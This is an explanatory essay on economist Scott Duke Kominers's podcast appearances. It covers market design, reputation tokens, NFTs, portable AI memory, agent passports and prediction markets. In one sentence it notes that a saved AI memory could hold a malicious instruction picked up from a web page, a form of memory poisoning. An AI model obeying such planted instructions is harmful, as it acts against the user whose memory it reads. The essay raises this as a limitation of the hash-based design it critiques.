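# Scott Duke Kominers's podcast appearances and talks on AI and crypto

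## Kominers's background and his case for tokens before AI agents

Scott Duke Kominers is an economist who works on market design, the branch of economics that designs the rules and infrastructure people use to trade or find a match. His personal website, *Scott Duke Kominers*, lists his main post as Sarofim-Rock Professor of Business Administration at Harvard Business School. He is also a research partner at a16z crypto, the arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that invests in blockchain businesses. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep, so that no single company controls the record. According to his a16z crypto staff profile, *Scott Duke Kominers*, he also advises marketplace companies and several projects in web3 (online services that run on blockchains and let users hold their own assets and take them elsewhere). He collects and creates NFTs (non-fungible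 tokens, each of which records ownership of one particular digital item), according to the publisher's description in Parnassus Books' *The Everything Token*. He or his employer therefore stands to gain commercially if founders accept his argument that tokens can create value. He argues mostly from examples and seldom from measurements.

Four of his longer conversations have transcripts: NFX's *Making Markets with Prof. Scott Duke Kominers (HBS) & James Currier* (2021), Every's *Market Design Masterclass*, a16z crypto's *Network Effects, Moats, & the Business of web3* (2023) and Bloomberg Businessweek's *Demystifying NFTs, Blockchains, and Web3 in Simple Terms* (2024). Most of the transcripts appear to be machine-generated, with garbled names, so they are more reliable for the general meaning of his remarks than for his exact wording.

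Most of the other appearances have only show notes or a short description. In 2022 he spoke on The Disruptive Voice, on a podcast episode titled *Scott Kominers*, on Game Changer's *Why market designers love NFTs* and on an auction design episode from a16z crypto. For a16z crypto he also gave a talk to startup founders, *Web3 business strategy* (2023); a research seminar, *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*; and a podcast interview about pricing. *The Everything Token*, the book on NFTs that he published with the marketing specialist Steve Kaczynski in January 2024, led to more appearances: Interintellect's *The Everything Token*, Afford Anything's *Harvard Business Professor Explains Investing in NFT's*, an interview with Mission Matters, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Professor Scott Kominers on NFTs and Brands* (2024) and a joint podcast with Kaczynski that the Harvard Kennedy School lists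 under Kominers (2024). He discusses AI more in his 2025 roundtable on AI and crypto, his episode on prediction markets and his appearances on TheCoordinate and First Principles.

| Date | Venue | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2021 | NFX | Marketplace design; NFTs as property rights | Transcript |
| 8 Feb 2022 | The Disruptive Voice | Market failure, trust, web3 | Show notes |
| 17 Mar 2022 | *Scott Kominers* | Market design, digital ownership | Show notes |
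| 24 May 2022 | Every | Reputation and token design | Transcript |
| 24 Oct 2022 | Game Changer | NFTs and new markets | Show notes |
| 2022 | a16z crypto | Auction design | Listing |
| 14 July 2023 | a16z crypto | Business strategy (talk) | Machine summary |
| 10 Sept 2023 | a16z crypto | Network effects and competition | Transcript |
| 25 Jan 2024 | Bloomberg Businessweek | *The Everything Token* | Transcript |
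| 29 Feb 2024 | Interintellect | *The Everything Token* (online salon) | Event notice |
| 28 May 2024 | Harvard Magazine | NFTs, brands, consumer protection | Article and video |
| 8 July 2024 | Kominers with Kaczynski | Bored Ape Yacht Club, an NFT brand | Description |
| Undated | Afford Anything | NFTs for investors | Show notes |
| Undated | Mission Matters | *The Everything Token* | Show notes |
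| Undated | a16z crypto | Pricing strategy | Show notes |
| Undated | Kominers | Redistribution (seminar) | Description |

### Market design and market failure

Kominers told Every that a market failure is any situation in which a market creates less value than it could. Marketplaces exist to provide rules or infrastructure that address the cause. His example is used cars. The seller knows whether a car runs well, but the average buyer cannot tell. Some people who would happily pay for a good car stay away for fear of getting a bad one, so fewer cars are sold than buyers and sellers would like. Economists call this the market for lemons. A marketplace can respond by repairing cars before selling them, as the company Shift did, or by insuring buyers against cars that do not work as described.

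Such guarantees can cost less than they seem to. Kominers told NFX, a venture firm with its own podcast, about the fundraising site GoFundMe, which promises to refund donors if an organizer misuses their money, even after it has been paid out. The promise gives GoFundMe a strong motive to check campaigns, so fraudsters have reason to avoid the site. Small campaigns draw mostly on friends and family, who know the organizer. When a campaign goes viral, GoFundMe sends a media team to promote it, and the team gets a close look at the people behind it.

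The host, James Currier, disliked the word "failure". He argued that nobody had been suffering from the lack of Twitter, and that many marketplaces offer something people had not thought of. Kominers replied that he meant any shortfall from a market's full "social potential", which for him included fairness as well as efficiency, and he granted that practically every market fails to some degree by this definition. A definition that broad cannot show where a new design is worth building. A little earlier in the conversation, Kominers had more usefully advised finding out what is stopping trades and choosing a design that deals with that cause.

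That advice is also a good test of his own case for blockchains. A ledger can show who has owned a car, but not whether the gearbox works, unless an honest inspector enters the result. Kominers acknowledged this gap to Every when he mentioned "rug-pulls", in which a token works exactly as coded but the seller doesn't keep their promises about it.

### How a skeptic changed his mind

*Market Design Masterclass* was an episode of a podcast for people building token-based products. The show's page, Every's *Tokens, But How?* (2022), dates it 24 May 2022. The hosts, Sari Azout and Joey DeBruin, first asked Kominers what had drawn him to crypto. He said he had followed it almost from the beginning but had started out as "a huge skeptic". He thought early projects pursued decentralization for its own sake, without making their products better. Decentralization has drawbacks, he argued, and central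 institutions exist because they are often better at coordinating people. By the time of the interview, he considered his dismissal of crypto a mistake, both intellectually and for his own finances.

Payments were the first thing to change his mind. His friend Christian Catalini brought him into the thinking around Diem, the digital currency that Facebook had started, and Quartz's *Scott Kominers* lists him as an economic adviser to Calibra, Facebook's digital currency arm. He came to see a shared payment system as something like the internet's basic infrastructure. Because many parties rely on it, it should not depend on one company or have a single point of failure, so decentralization was part of what made the product valuable. It could also lower the cost of sending money across borders, though he said in the same answer that people can reasonably disagree about whether a central or a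 decentralized system handles remittances better.

Kominers called NFTs the "much bigger light bulb". Players had long traded digital items within a video game, but not outside it, because only the game's operator could verify who owned what. Digital art had sold before too, with a gallery or some other trusted body certifying the sale. An NFT puts the ownership record on a public ledger that any service can read, so a market can form without the operator or the gallery. He had made this argument about property rights to NFX the year before. It is stronger than the payments argument because it identifies something missing that the token supplies, a portable record of ownership. The record's value still depends on whether other services honor it.

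### Why reputation needs two tokens

Much of the interview concerned an essay on reputation systems that Kominers had written with Jad Esber, a former student. A token here is a unit on a ledger that can represent money, access, ownership or reputation. Kominers and Esber assume that a platform wants its contributors to be able to turn their standing into some kind of reward. Azout doubted that this was wise, since people who write restaurant reviews for free may lose interest once a small payment puts a price on their work. Kominers agreed that it depends on the users. He had advised the question-and-answer site Quora, where some writers opted out of a payment program because they wrote for fun. He added that rewards need not be money, and that Wikipedia might keep more of its editors if it showed them how many people had read their edits.

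DeBruin then brought up Reddit's karma points, which members earn when others approve of their posts. If members could trade karma, newcomers could buy influence they had not earned. Kominers answered that this is why a platform needs two tokens.

Kominers said that a single token that has to serve as both reputation and currency ends up serving as neither. While the token is a reliable sign of good work, people want it, and those who have not done the work buy it. A member who bought 500 points then looks the same as one who earned them. Observers stop trusting the number, and the price falls because buyers were paying for that trust.

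His solution is to make the reputation token non-transferable and have it generate a second, tradable token on a schedule. A member with 500 reputation points might receive five tradable tokens a month and could spend or sell them without losing any points. The reputation token can also carry privileges, such as moderator powers. The tradable token should buy things that the platform wants to ration but would let anyone have, such as animations on posts.

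The logic holds only if the platform stops people from selling whole accounts, since a buyer who takes over a login also takes over its reputation. The interview does not address that problem. Azout asked what would make the tradable token worth anything. Kominers said that adding a token "is not the source of value," which has to come from what people can do with the token. He said that adding one could even destroy value if users speculate and then lose confidence in the platform, and pointed to the boom and bust in initial coin offerings, in which startups sold newly made tokens to the public.

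### The LinkedIn example

The hosts asked him to apply the scheme to LinkedIn, where users can endorse each other's skills. Kominers saw two defects in these endorsements. Endorsers give up nothing by endorsing someone, so an endorsement carries little information, and readers can't tell whether the endorser is a good judge or just generous.

Kominers proposed making LinkedIn endorsements scarce, perhaps one a week, or charging tokens for them. Endorsing one colleague would then mean passing over another, so endorsements would be more informative. Endorsers would also build a record. If Kominers praised someone's economic thinking and that person later got a job as a research economist, his score as a judge would rise a little. High-scoring judges would receive tradable tokens, and LinkedIn would charge those tokens for InMail, its paid messages to strangers. A judge could spend the tokens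 on messages or sell them to a recruiter, who would in effect be paying for the information that helped find the candidate.

He called the design off the cuff. Its use of hiring to check endorsements is flawed because an endorsement may itself help the candidate get hired. The score would also favor judges who endorse people with obvious prospects over those who notice neglected talent.

The hosts' more basic objection was that LinkedIn didn't need a blockchain. Azout said it could cap endorsements tomorrow and sell message credits from its own database, and DeBruin said that "none of these things require Web3 at all." Kominers conceded most of this. He said an internal LinkedIn currency would already be a token, and if users could buy and sell it for cash, it would do much of what a blockchain version would do. An established company wouldn't need a blockchain to make people trust its record-keeping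 either. Travelers trust airlines to keep count of their miles, even though airlines sometimes devalue them, but a small, unknown platform might need a blockchain to earn that trust.

That left interoperability, the ability of separate services to read and use the same data or assets. He imagined a firm specializing in university careers fairs that could buy LinkedIn tokens on the open market and give them to students, who would use them to write to employers. LinkedIn would gain activity without building the product or negotiating with each university.

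In this example, tokens have the real but narrow advantage that the careers firm does not have to ask permission. LinkedIn could instead sell credits in bulk to universities, as Kominers noted, or open a conventional software interface to outside developers. The students' tokens are also worth having only while LinkedIn accepts them for messages, even though a public ledger can prevent the company from deleting them.

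### Why an established platform would open its data

DeBruin asked what LinkedIn would gain by sharing its users' professional reputations, since its power comes from controlling them and keeping them out of rivals' reach. Kominers said that such a company would give up some profit in the short run and gain more later, because users who own part of a platform identify with it and help it grow. As evidence, he cited Uniswap and SushiSwap, two nearly identical crypto exchanges whose users still had a favorite, which suggests that people can feel loyal to an open service. But both exchanges were open from the start and never had a closed, profitable store of data to give away.

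His later analysis makes the incumbent's choice look harder. In the 2023 episode, a16z crypto's host Sonal Chokshi took him through the "five forces" of the business scholar Michael Porter: rivalry among existing firms, new entrants, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. Kominers judged that open data strengthens all five. Entrants can build on public records, anyone can copy open code, and users can leave with their assets. A rival can also read the ledger to find a platform's best customers and pay them to switch, which the industry calls a vampire attack. Airlines already match the status of a competitor's frequent fliers, but the traveler has to apply and send proof, whereas on a blockchain the proof is public. If LinkedIn put its endorsement scores on a blockchain, competitors could identify its most valuable judges.

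He saw two defenses. One was the loyalty of users who share in ownership, though he admitted nobody had yet seen this work at scale. The other was embeddedness, where so many services rely on a product that dropping it becomes impractical. His example was Gmail, whose accounts people use to log in to other websites, and he agreed with Chokshi that the Chinese payment service Alipay was another. But both became embedded as closed systems, each controlled by one company. By the end of the conversation, he was saying that the industry still had to work out how web3 businesses would keep enough of the value they create. Chokshi brought up AI once, saying it would speed up the combining of digital components, and Kominers agreed without elaborating.

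Incumbents have sometimes supported tokens. In a January newspaper column, Kominers (2022) discussed Twitter's new feature for using NFTs as profile pictures and reports of similar plans at Facebook and Instagram. Displaying outside assets gives a company's users something new without requiring the company to share its own data, so these cases do not show that LinkedIn would export reputations. Kominers also told Every that a platform that won't let users take their assets elsewhere will be at a disadvantage once its competitors allow it. That may be right, but the competitors would have to move first. His advice in *3 takeaways on market design for web3 builders* that new protocols should support outside developers and get into as many applications as possible fits the argument better, because a newcomer has little to lose by being open.

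### NFTs, consumer protection and redistribution

*The Everything Token* came out in a poor market. The hosts at Bloomberg Businessweek pointed out that global NFT sales had fallen 63% in 2023, to $8.7 billion. Kominers replied that the previous six to nine months had brought more realistic uses than the boom had, starting with event tickets. He called NFTs "a strictly better technology" for resale because a seller can email the same QR code to fifteen buyers, while an NFT has only one owner at a time. This compares NFTs with a weak alternative, since a ticket company can cancel the old code in its own database and issue a new one to the buyer. He also applied his LinkedIn argument to tickets, saying that a restaurant near the theater could offer ticket holders a free drink without dealing with the organizer.

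This was also the first of the transcribed interviews in which he brought up AI himself. He said deepfakes make it more important for people to have an identity record they can carry between platforms, and that an NFT can serve as one. An NFT can show that a visitor controls a particular digital wallet, but not that a face or voice is genuine, and a thief who has the wallet's key will pass the same check.

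He was more cautious about consumer protection. When the Bloomberg hosts asked who should regulate NFTs, he said he had no clear answer, because the same token can begin as a collectible and later become a ticket or the basis of a rewards program. He returned to consumer protection four months later in a video interview, which the Harvard Kennedy School lists under Kominers (2024). Harvard Magazine's article introducing the interview describes brands that use NFTs to authenticate luxury goods and suggests that a diamond tied to a token cannot be counterfeited while the link holds. This raises the used-car problem again, because someone still has to check that the diamond matches the record. The claim about diamonds is the magazine's, and the article prints none of Kominers's answers. Neither the article nor the Kennedy School's summary mentions AI.

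Nor does the description of his seminar talk, *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, which concerns public resources that governments give away or sell below the price at which demand would equal supply. If three hundred people apply for a hundred subsidized apartments, selling to the highest bidders gives the apartments to those who will pay most, but people may bid low because they are poor, not because they need a home less. A low price with a lottery reaches more of the poor but gives some apartments to people who value them less. Kominers presented a model of this trade-off between efficiency and equity. The same trade-off arises in his LinkedIn scheme, where recruiters with large budgets could buy most of the message tokens and leave job seekers with few.

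## Identity and memory that users carry between AI systems

In the June 2025 a16z crypto article *AI x crypto crossovers*, Kominers applied his argument for portable records to what AI systems know about their users. Seven members of the firm's crypto team proposed eleven ideas in the article, and Kominers wrote three of the entries alone and two with colleagues. On 16 July he and five of the other contributors discussed the ideas in a podcast roundtable, *11 Ideas for AI x Crypto*.

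The podcast's show notes from a16z crypto list the speakers and timestamps. Kominers's part seems to run from about 10:07 to 24:13 and covers AI memory, vibe coding (building software by telling an AI what to make), shared registries and honkaku mysteries (a Japanese style of puzzle detective story). The notes don't indicate what the mysteries were meant to illustrate. The article is a better guide to his reasoning, and its bylines show which ideas were his.

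| Idea | Author in the article | Presenter in the roundtable |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | Kominers | Kominers |
| Universal identity for agents | Sam Broner | Broner |
| Proof of personhood | Jay Drain and Kominers | Drain |
| Keeping vibe-coded apps in sync | Broner and Kominers | Probably Kominers |
| Registries for intellectual property | Kominers | Probably Kominers |

### The case for portable context

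Persistent context is background about a user or task that an AI system keeps from one session or service to the next. Kominers's argument for putting it on a blockchain has four premises:

1. An AI system is more helpful when it knows a user's projects, communication style and preferences.
2. Each provider holds this context separately, so people have to supply it again when they switch.
3. Users would gain by carrying their context with them.
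4. A blockchain is a good way to hold it, because it is open to any service, including ones that do not exist yet.

Kominers called blockchains "potentially the only solution" that would both work with future systems and commit everyone to interoperability. The shorter version of his entry in a16z crypto's *Special edition* newsletter includes the same claim.

*The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, supports the first premise. It came out of a workshop the institute organized with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business, and argues that capable models are now plentiful, so the quality of a personalized service depends increasingly on what it knows about the person. However, the report doesn't measure the benefit, and it acknowledges that today's benchmarks test isolated tasks, while memory affects results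 over months or years. Outdated memory can also make results worse.

Kominers's second premise, that users often had to repeat themselves even when they opened a new chat in the same app, was already partly out of date in June 2025. ChatGPT had introduced memory in February 2024 and Gemini in February 2025, and Claude followed in September 2025, according to *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026). But these features make switching harder, because users now leave more behind. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, among other sources, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

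Some evidence suggests that people want to put their personal data to wider use. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) cites OpenClaw, an AI agent that people give their local files and login details, even though doing so is very insecure. The organization promotes data portability, so it has an interest in finding such demand, but the behavior it describes is better evidence than a survey would be. It shows that people want an AI to have their context, but not necessarily that they want every AI to have all of it.

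### Moving a project between two services

Suppose a programmer has spent a month using ChatGPT to build an appointment system for a dental clinic and wants to finish it in Claude. ChatGPT has stored her preferred programming language, the clinic's rule against same-day bookings, a note that her first attempt to sync the calendars failed, and her complaint that the clinic pays late.

She can already move all this by hand. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt she can paste into ChatGPT to request everything it remembers about her. She can delete the line about late payment from the answer before pasting it into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries that she can review. She moves the code as ordinary files.

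The method is crude because she has to trust ChatGPT to produce a complete list. Anthropic also calls the import feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar tool that also accepts whole chat histories in files of up to 5 GB. Google uses the imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. It does not offer the tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

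European data protection law also requires companies to transfer a user's data directly to another service on request, but the Data Transfer Initiative found that, with few exceptions, this was still a work in progress in March 2026. Six months later, in *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), the organization was still asking whether a user's personal data sits with the model, in the software that runs the model, or in a separate store of context.

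Copying and pasting is enough if the programmer switches services once. It works badly if she wants to use both at once, with each having access to what she did in the other. Kominers has this more ambitious goal in mind when he describes a "context layer" that all her AI systems share.

### What a blockchain would add

Kominers's entry describes context as a set of "persistent digital assets" that a user loads at the start of a session. It does not specify what would go on the ledger or who could read it. The simplest design would put the programmer's memory itself on a public blockchain. Anyone could then read about the clinic's late payments, and she could never delete the note. Encrypting it first would help, but the encrypted copy would stay public permanently, so anyone could read it if her key leaked or someone later found a flaw in the encryption.

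A more sensible design keeps the memory off the ledger. The programmer's software encrypts the file, stores it with an ordinary storage company and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then posts the hash to the ledger and signs the entry with her private key. When she switches to Claude, she hands over the file and the key that decrypts it. Claude's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one on the ledger. If the two match, the file is the one she registered. The ledger also shows whether she has registered a newer version.

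In this design, Anthropic can read the memory because Claude has to read it to use it, but the storage company cannot. The public can see the hash and the time of each update. This could reveal when she works and, if she uses one digital wallet for everything, perhaps for whom.

The ledger adds little here, because a digital signature stored with the file would also prove that nobody had altered it. The ledger also provides a public order of versions that no company can rewrite, which is useful when people who distrust each other disagree about the record. The programmer is only moving her own notes, so she has no such dispute. Her case also differs from the event tickets that Kominers discussed with Bloomberg, because a ticket should have only one owner at a time, while she wants a copy of her project notes in each AI service she uses.

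Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a memory is true or safe. If ChatGPT had picked up a malicious instruction from a web page and saved it, the hash would still match.

Kominers thought a blockchain might be the only solution for the two remaining properties, compatibility with future systems and a commitment to interoperability. Plain text does well on compatibility, because language models can read notes that weren't written specifically for them. On interoperability, a blockchain can keep the programmer's record available, but it cannot force OpenAI to write to it or Anthropic to read from it. In his earlier example, LinkedIn could likewise have chosen whether to honor tokens. A legal duty would bind the companies more tightly. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) proposed requiring AI applications to make a user's memory available to rivals through the Model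 Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to outside tools and data. They compared this with the rules that made banks share customer data.

Kominers also suggested that people could license their expertise to AI systems while keeping custody of the data. This is a better use for a ledger, since buyers and sellers may well disagree about who owns what, but a ledger would not stop a buyer's system from keeping a copy of what it read. He mentioned that users of Poe, a chatbot platform, could already rent out their custom bots without a blockchain.

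### Portable memory without a blockchain

Several groups have proposed ways to carry AI memory between systems without a ledger. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues at the software company MacPaw designed Portable Memory, a format that stores a user's AI memory as a folder of readable files with checksums and an optional signature. The user can keep the folder anywhere and open it offline.

Removing a memory is difficult because a system may have derived other things from it, such as summaries or search indexes. Portable Memory records each deletion along with a list of the derived items that were deleted too. A service that imports the folder applies the deletions first, so an old backup cannot restore a deleted memory. If the programmer erased her complaint about the clinic, the deletion would carry over with the project. The designers acknowledge that adoption is unproven. They wrote both existing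 implementations, and the only product that uses the format is also theirs.

*The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026) proposes a signed file that the user's own software encrypts before storing it. This protects the memory from the storage provider, again without a blockchain. The document is an experimental draft by one person.

A file is less convenient for someone who works in two services every day. For such users, the workshop report by Stanford HAI proposes a shared memory store with a gatekeeper. When Claude asked about the dental project, the gatekeeper would check what the programmer had allowed, send the booking rule and the note about calendars, and leave out the complaint. It would also log the request. She could withdraw permission later, but that would not take back what Claude had already received. The gatekeeper has to read the memories to choose among them, so a blockchain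 of encrypted entries could not replace it. The report suggests running the gatekeeper on the user's device where possible.

Earlier attempts at user-controlled data stores struggled, according to the same report, partly because people had to host them themselves and few services supported them. Asking users to look after a crypto wallet would probably make adoption harder. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) also lists poor usability as a barrier, along with incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services. A ledger doesn't show whether the receiving service will look after the data. The Data Transfer Initiative is instead working on a registry that vets recipients, according to its *AI & Data Portability*, and it has published a common format for AI conversations.

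The closest work to Kominers's proposal comes from a community group that began in June 2026 at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. W3C's *Call for Participation in AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group* (2026) describes encrypted units of memory, keys derived from the user's wallet and receipts on a public blockchain for auditing. W3C's *Version 1.0 Charter Adopted* (2026) adds permissions that users can revoke and "cryptographic erasure", or destroying the key so that nobody can read the data. Even in this design, the blockchain's role is to hold receipts. The work is also at an early stage, and W3C reports that an editor at the Internet Engineering Task Force, another standards body, has ended consideration of the draft protocol on which the group relies.

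### Shared software and registries

Kominers and Broner saw a related problem in vibe coding. When everyone can make their own software, two programs that do the same job may store their results differently, and a change in an outside component can break either one. They proposed shared "synchrony layers", software that connects the programs and updates continually as they change. People who improved the connections would earn rewards and own part of the system.

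They argued that co-owners would have reason not to add harmful code, just as Microsoft has reason not to corrupt its own .docx file format. But Microsoft would bear nearly all the damage to its business, while someone who owned a thousandth of a synchrony layer would bear only a thousandth of its loss in value and could make far more by stealing data through it. The system would still need people to review the code, as open-source projects do now, but it has the advantage that it might pay them.

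In his entry on registries, Kominers argued that creators need a public record of their work that AI systems can check and use to buy licenses. He acknowledged that many people doubt that technology can protect intellectual property, and answered that creators could earn money by encouraging remixes instead of trying to prevent them. He described the blockchain record as "immutable proof of provenance". The record proves who registered a work and when, but a thief can register a drawing before the artist does.

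### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real, unique person. Drain presented the idea in the roundtable, and he and Kominers wrote the article's entry on it. Their main example was World, which scans a person's iris and issues a digital ID. A website can then check that a visitor has an ID without learning who the visitor is. Drain and Kominers argued that a central issuer can revoke IDs, charge fees or help with surveillance, while any website can accept a decentralized ID without asking permission.

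Storing IDs on a blockchain does not decentralize the iris scan, so users still have to trust whoever makes and runs the scanners. A valid ID shows only that a person enrolled, and that person could sell the ID or lend it to an AI agent. The scheme would still make large bot armies more expensive, since each account would need a different human behind it. Drain and Kominers acknowledged that few real uses had reached "meaningful scale", but they expected growth because each website that accepts an ID makes it more useful.

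Some of the wording in their entry reappears in a16z crypto's *AI needs crypto*, which names no author. The article also concludes that blockchains "are not optional infrastructure" for an internet full of AI agents. This is a stronger claim than any in Kominers's entry on context, where he called blockchains only "potentially" the sole solution, and it is best read as the firm's position.

### Passports for AI agents

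Broner's idea concerns the identity of the agent, not the user. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or firm, and the same agent may operate in email, a chat channel and another company's product. He argued that it needs a single "passport" so that anyone dealing with it can find out whom it works for, what it can do, which version it is and how to pay it. He thought a blockchain could provide this without giving control to any platform, though he acknowledged that integrated products such as Amazon's currently offer a better experience.

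Others are using signed credentials to meet the need he describes. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, explains that a trusted issuer signs a statement, for instance that an agent may spend up to a set amount on travel for a particular user between two dates. The agent presents the statement to the airline, which checks the signature. One such system, KYAPay, puts the agent's identity, spending limit and permitted merchants in a single token (a signed piece of data, not a crypto asset). Another, MCP-I, adds identity to the Model Context Protocol and checks whether the agent still has permission each time it acts.

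Both systems can use decentralized identifiers, which belong to the person or agent they identify rather than to a provider such as Google. Some of these identifiers are recorded on a blockchain, while others need only an ordinary website. Official identity systems are further behind. European banks will have to accept the EU's new digital identity wallet by November 2027, but the foundation notes that the wallet is designed for a human to approve each transaction and has no way to give an agent a weekly budget.

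The best argument for a ledger is that it could keep a reliable record of what agents have done. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) describes the Advanced AI Society, a group that wants agents to prove they have authorization for each action and to keep logs they cannot falsify. Its leader, Tricia Wang, argues that people currently have to trust either the AI companies or an outside evaluator. The group would use distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, hosts the first version of the group's standard.

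This case is stronger than the one for personal memory, because an agent's operator may want to change the log after something goes wrong, and the people harmed have good reason not to trust it. But an independent log does not have to be a blockchain. Web browsers already rely on public logs of website security certificates. A small number of organizations run these logs, and outsiders can check them for tampering.

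## Prediction markets and markets for AI agents

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so they can read the prices as forecasts. Kominers discussed these markets at length on a podcast with Sonal Chokshi and Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, shortly after the November 2024 US presidential election. The September 2025 reissue, a16z crypto's *Prediction markets*, has a transcript that names each speaker. It shows that Tabarrok made some of the points a listener might credit to Kominers, including the main one about AI.

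### How a price becomes a forecast

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing if she loses, and it trades at 62 cents. A trader who thinks she has a 70% chance values the contract at 70 cents and expects to make 8 cents on each. Another trader, who puts her chance at 50%, can bet against her for 38 cents and expects to make 12. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until neither side wants to trade more. An outsider can then read the price as a forecast of roughly 62%, but not an exact one, because traders pay fees, wait for their money and have different amounts to bet.

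The forecast is weaker when few people trade or when the traders know little. Tabarrok described a thin market as a few people betting small amounts. Kominers preferred a definition based on information, in which a market is thick when its price combines many different, well-founded signals. Money matters because it pays for research. A trader who can win at most $1,000 won't spend $10,000 on a better estimate.

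The two economists disagreed about the prediction markets of 2016, which had given both Brexit and Donald Trump's victory low odds. Kominers blamed narrow participation, saying that the traders were concentrated in a few places and had little to gain from finding out what people elsewhere thought. Tabarrok objected that a 40% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. He said that the proper test is whether events priced at 40 cents happen about 40% of the time, and that the markets pass it.

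Kominers's complaint still holds, even though Tabarrok is right about the test. If each party won half of all elections, a market that priced every race at 50 cents would pass the test perfectly, but its prices wouldn't help anyone predict who would win a given race.

### Designing around a thin market

Tabarrok had a good explanation for why useful prediction markets are rare. Farmers trade wheat to protect themselves against price changes, and professional forecasters can profit from trading with them. A market on an obscure policy question has nobody who needs that protection. It has only the professionals, whom he called sharks, and they don't want to trade only with each other.

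One remedy is a subsidy, and Tabarrok gave the example of Hewlett-Packard, which gave employees about $100 each to bet on printer sales. Kominers suggested non-transferable tokens that people could use only to make forecasts. Successful forecasters would earn more tokens and might use their record to get a job, much as high-scoring judges would benefit in his LinkedIn scheme. Chokshi doubted that this required crypto. Kominers agreed that any internal marker would do, but preferred an open system because outsiders could then verify the record.

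His other remedy was to replace the market with peer prediction, in which an organizer asks people what they believe and what they think others believe. Someone who privately disliked a film will tend to expect more people to dislike it, so a mismatch between the two answers suggests the first was a lie. The organizer doesn't have to wait for an event before paying people for how well they predicted everyone's answers. Kominers cited a field study by his Harvard colleagues Reshmaan Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Ben Roth, who asked people in a developing country which of their neighbors would succeed in business. He said this method predicted success better than telling people their answers would decide who got funding, which tempts them to name their friends.

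Kominers also warned that traders may herd, following a prominent poll they distrust because they expect everyone else to follow it. He suggested slowing trading, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers, though he thought no design could remove the problem entirely.

### Blockchains and AI traders

When Chokshi asked which features of crypto mattered, Tabarrok answered that crypto was probably not necessary. He thought the leading crypto market had done well because it was open to almost everyone outside the United States. Kominers said he "totally" agreed, then added that crypto helps with commitment. An organizer who promises to pay forecasters in six months may not do so, whereas a program on a blockchain can hold the money and pay it out by a rule that everyone can inspect.

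He thought this mattered most where institutions are weak or the stakes are too small to interest them. His example of small stakes was a $5 bet on whether the Kentucky Derby winner's name has a prime number of letters. Hewlett-Packard's employees had little need for a blockchain because they already trusted their employer to run a market.

The program can commit to paying the winner, but it needs an oracle, a source of information about what happened, to determine who won. Kominers pointed out that a large bettor who controlled the oracle could report the wrong winner and disappear with the money. He suggested dividing control of the oracle among many parties. That makes fraud harder, but people still have to interpret a badly worded contract.

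Tabarrok made the argument about AI, citing an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which suggests that AI traders could make forecasting cheap enough for markets on much smaller questions. Tabarrok added that a blockchain suits these traders because nobody there needs to know that a trader is an AI. Kominers interjected "oh yes" when Tabarrok said that decentralized systems might become more useful, but did not develop the point. Kominers's definition of thickness suggests a problem with relying on AI traders, because a thousand of them that run on the same model and read the same news would place many bets but contribute few independent signals.

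### What people bet on in 2026

At the end of the episode, Kominers described betting as a continuum. Events at one end are so random that research hardly helps, and he put sports fairly near that end. At the other end, traders bet only on what other traders will do. Prediction markets are valuable in between, where people can find out something worth knowing.

Most of the money has since gone to sports. Monthly trading on the two largest sites, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mainly because of sports (Radde 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*). Sports makes up roughly 90% of volume on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% on Polymarket (Asterisk 2026). Politics accounted for 4% of Kalshi's volume and 32% of Polymarket's in Pew Research Center's analysis of data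 through April 2026.

Elections still attract money. Radde (2026) calculated in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that traders exchanged $2.7 billion on the midterms, but that is about a twentieth of what the two sites handled in July alone. On Sunday 13 September, American football accounted for 59% of prediction market volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). That percentage is based on potential payouts, so a contract bought for 5 cents counts as a full dollar.

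The Asterisk article also tests whether the boom has improved the more useful forecasts. Its writer, who set up Google's current internal prediction market, reviewed about 194,000 markets and judged 6,797 potentially useful. Trading in them peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, roughly a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. This fits Kominers's definition better than Tabarrok's, since a market can attract a lot of money without gathering much information.

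Conflict and other risk markets come closest to the original hopes. The article counts 2,821 of them, with $3.8 billion in volume. In June 2025, when many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of a US strike on Iran, market prices implied a 58% chance, and the strike followed. Public health markets have done badly. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000 in trading, and a week before the Omicron variant caused a surge in German cases, the price in one market implied a 3% chance of it. The article's writer now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, and suspects that people will get most of their forecasts from chatbots. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it points to a gap in the case for AI traders, because a company with a good AI forecaster can ask it directly and may not need a market.

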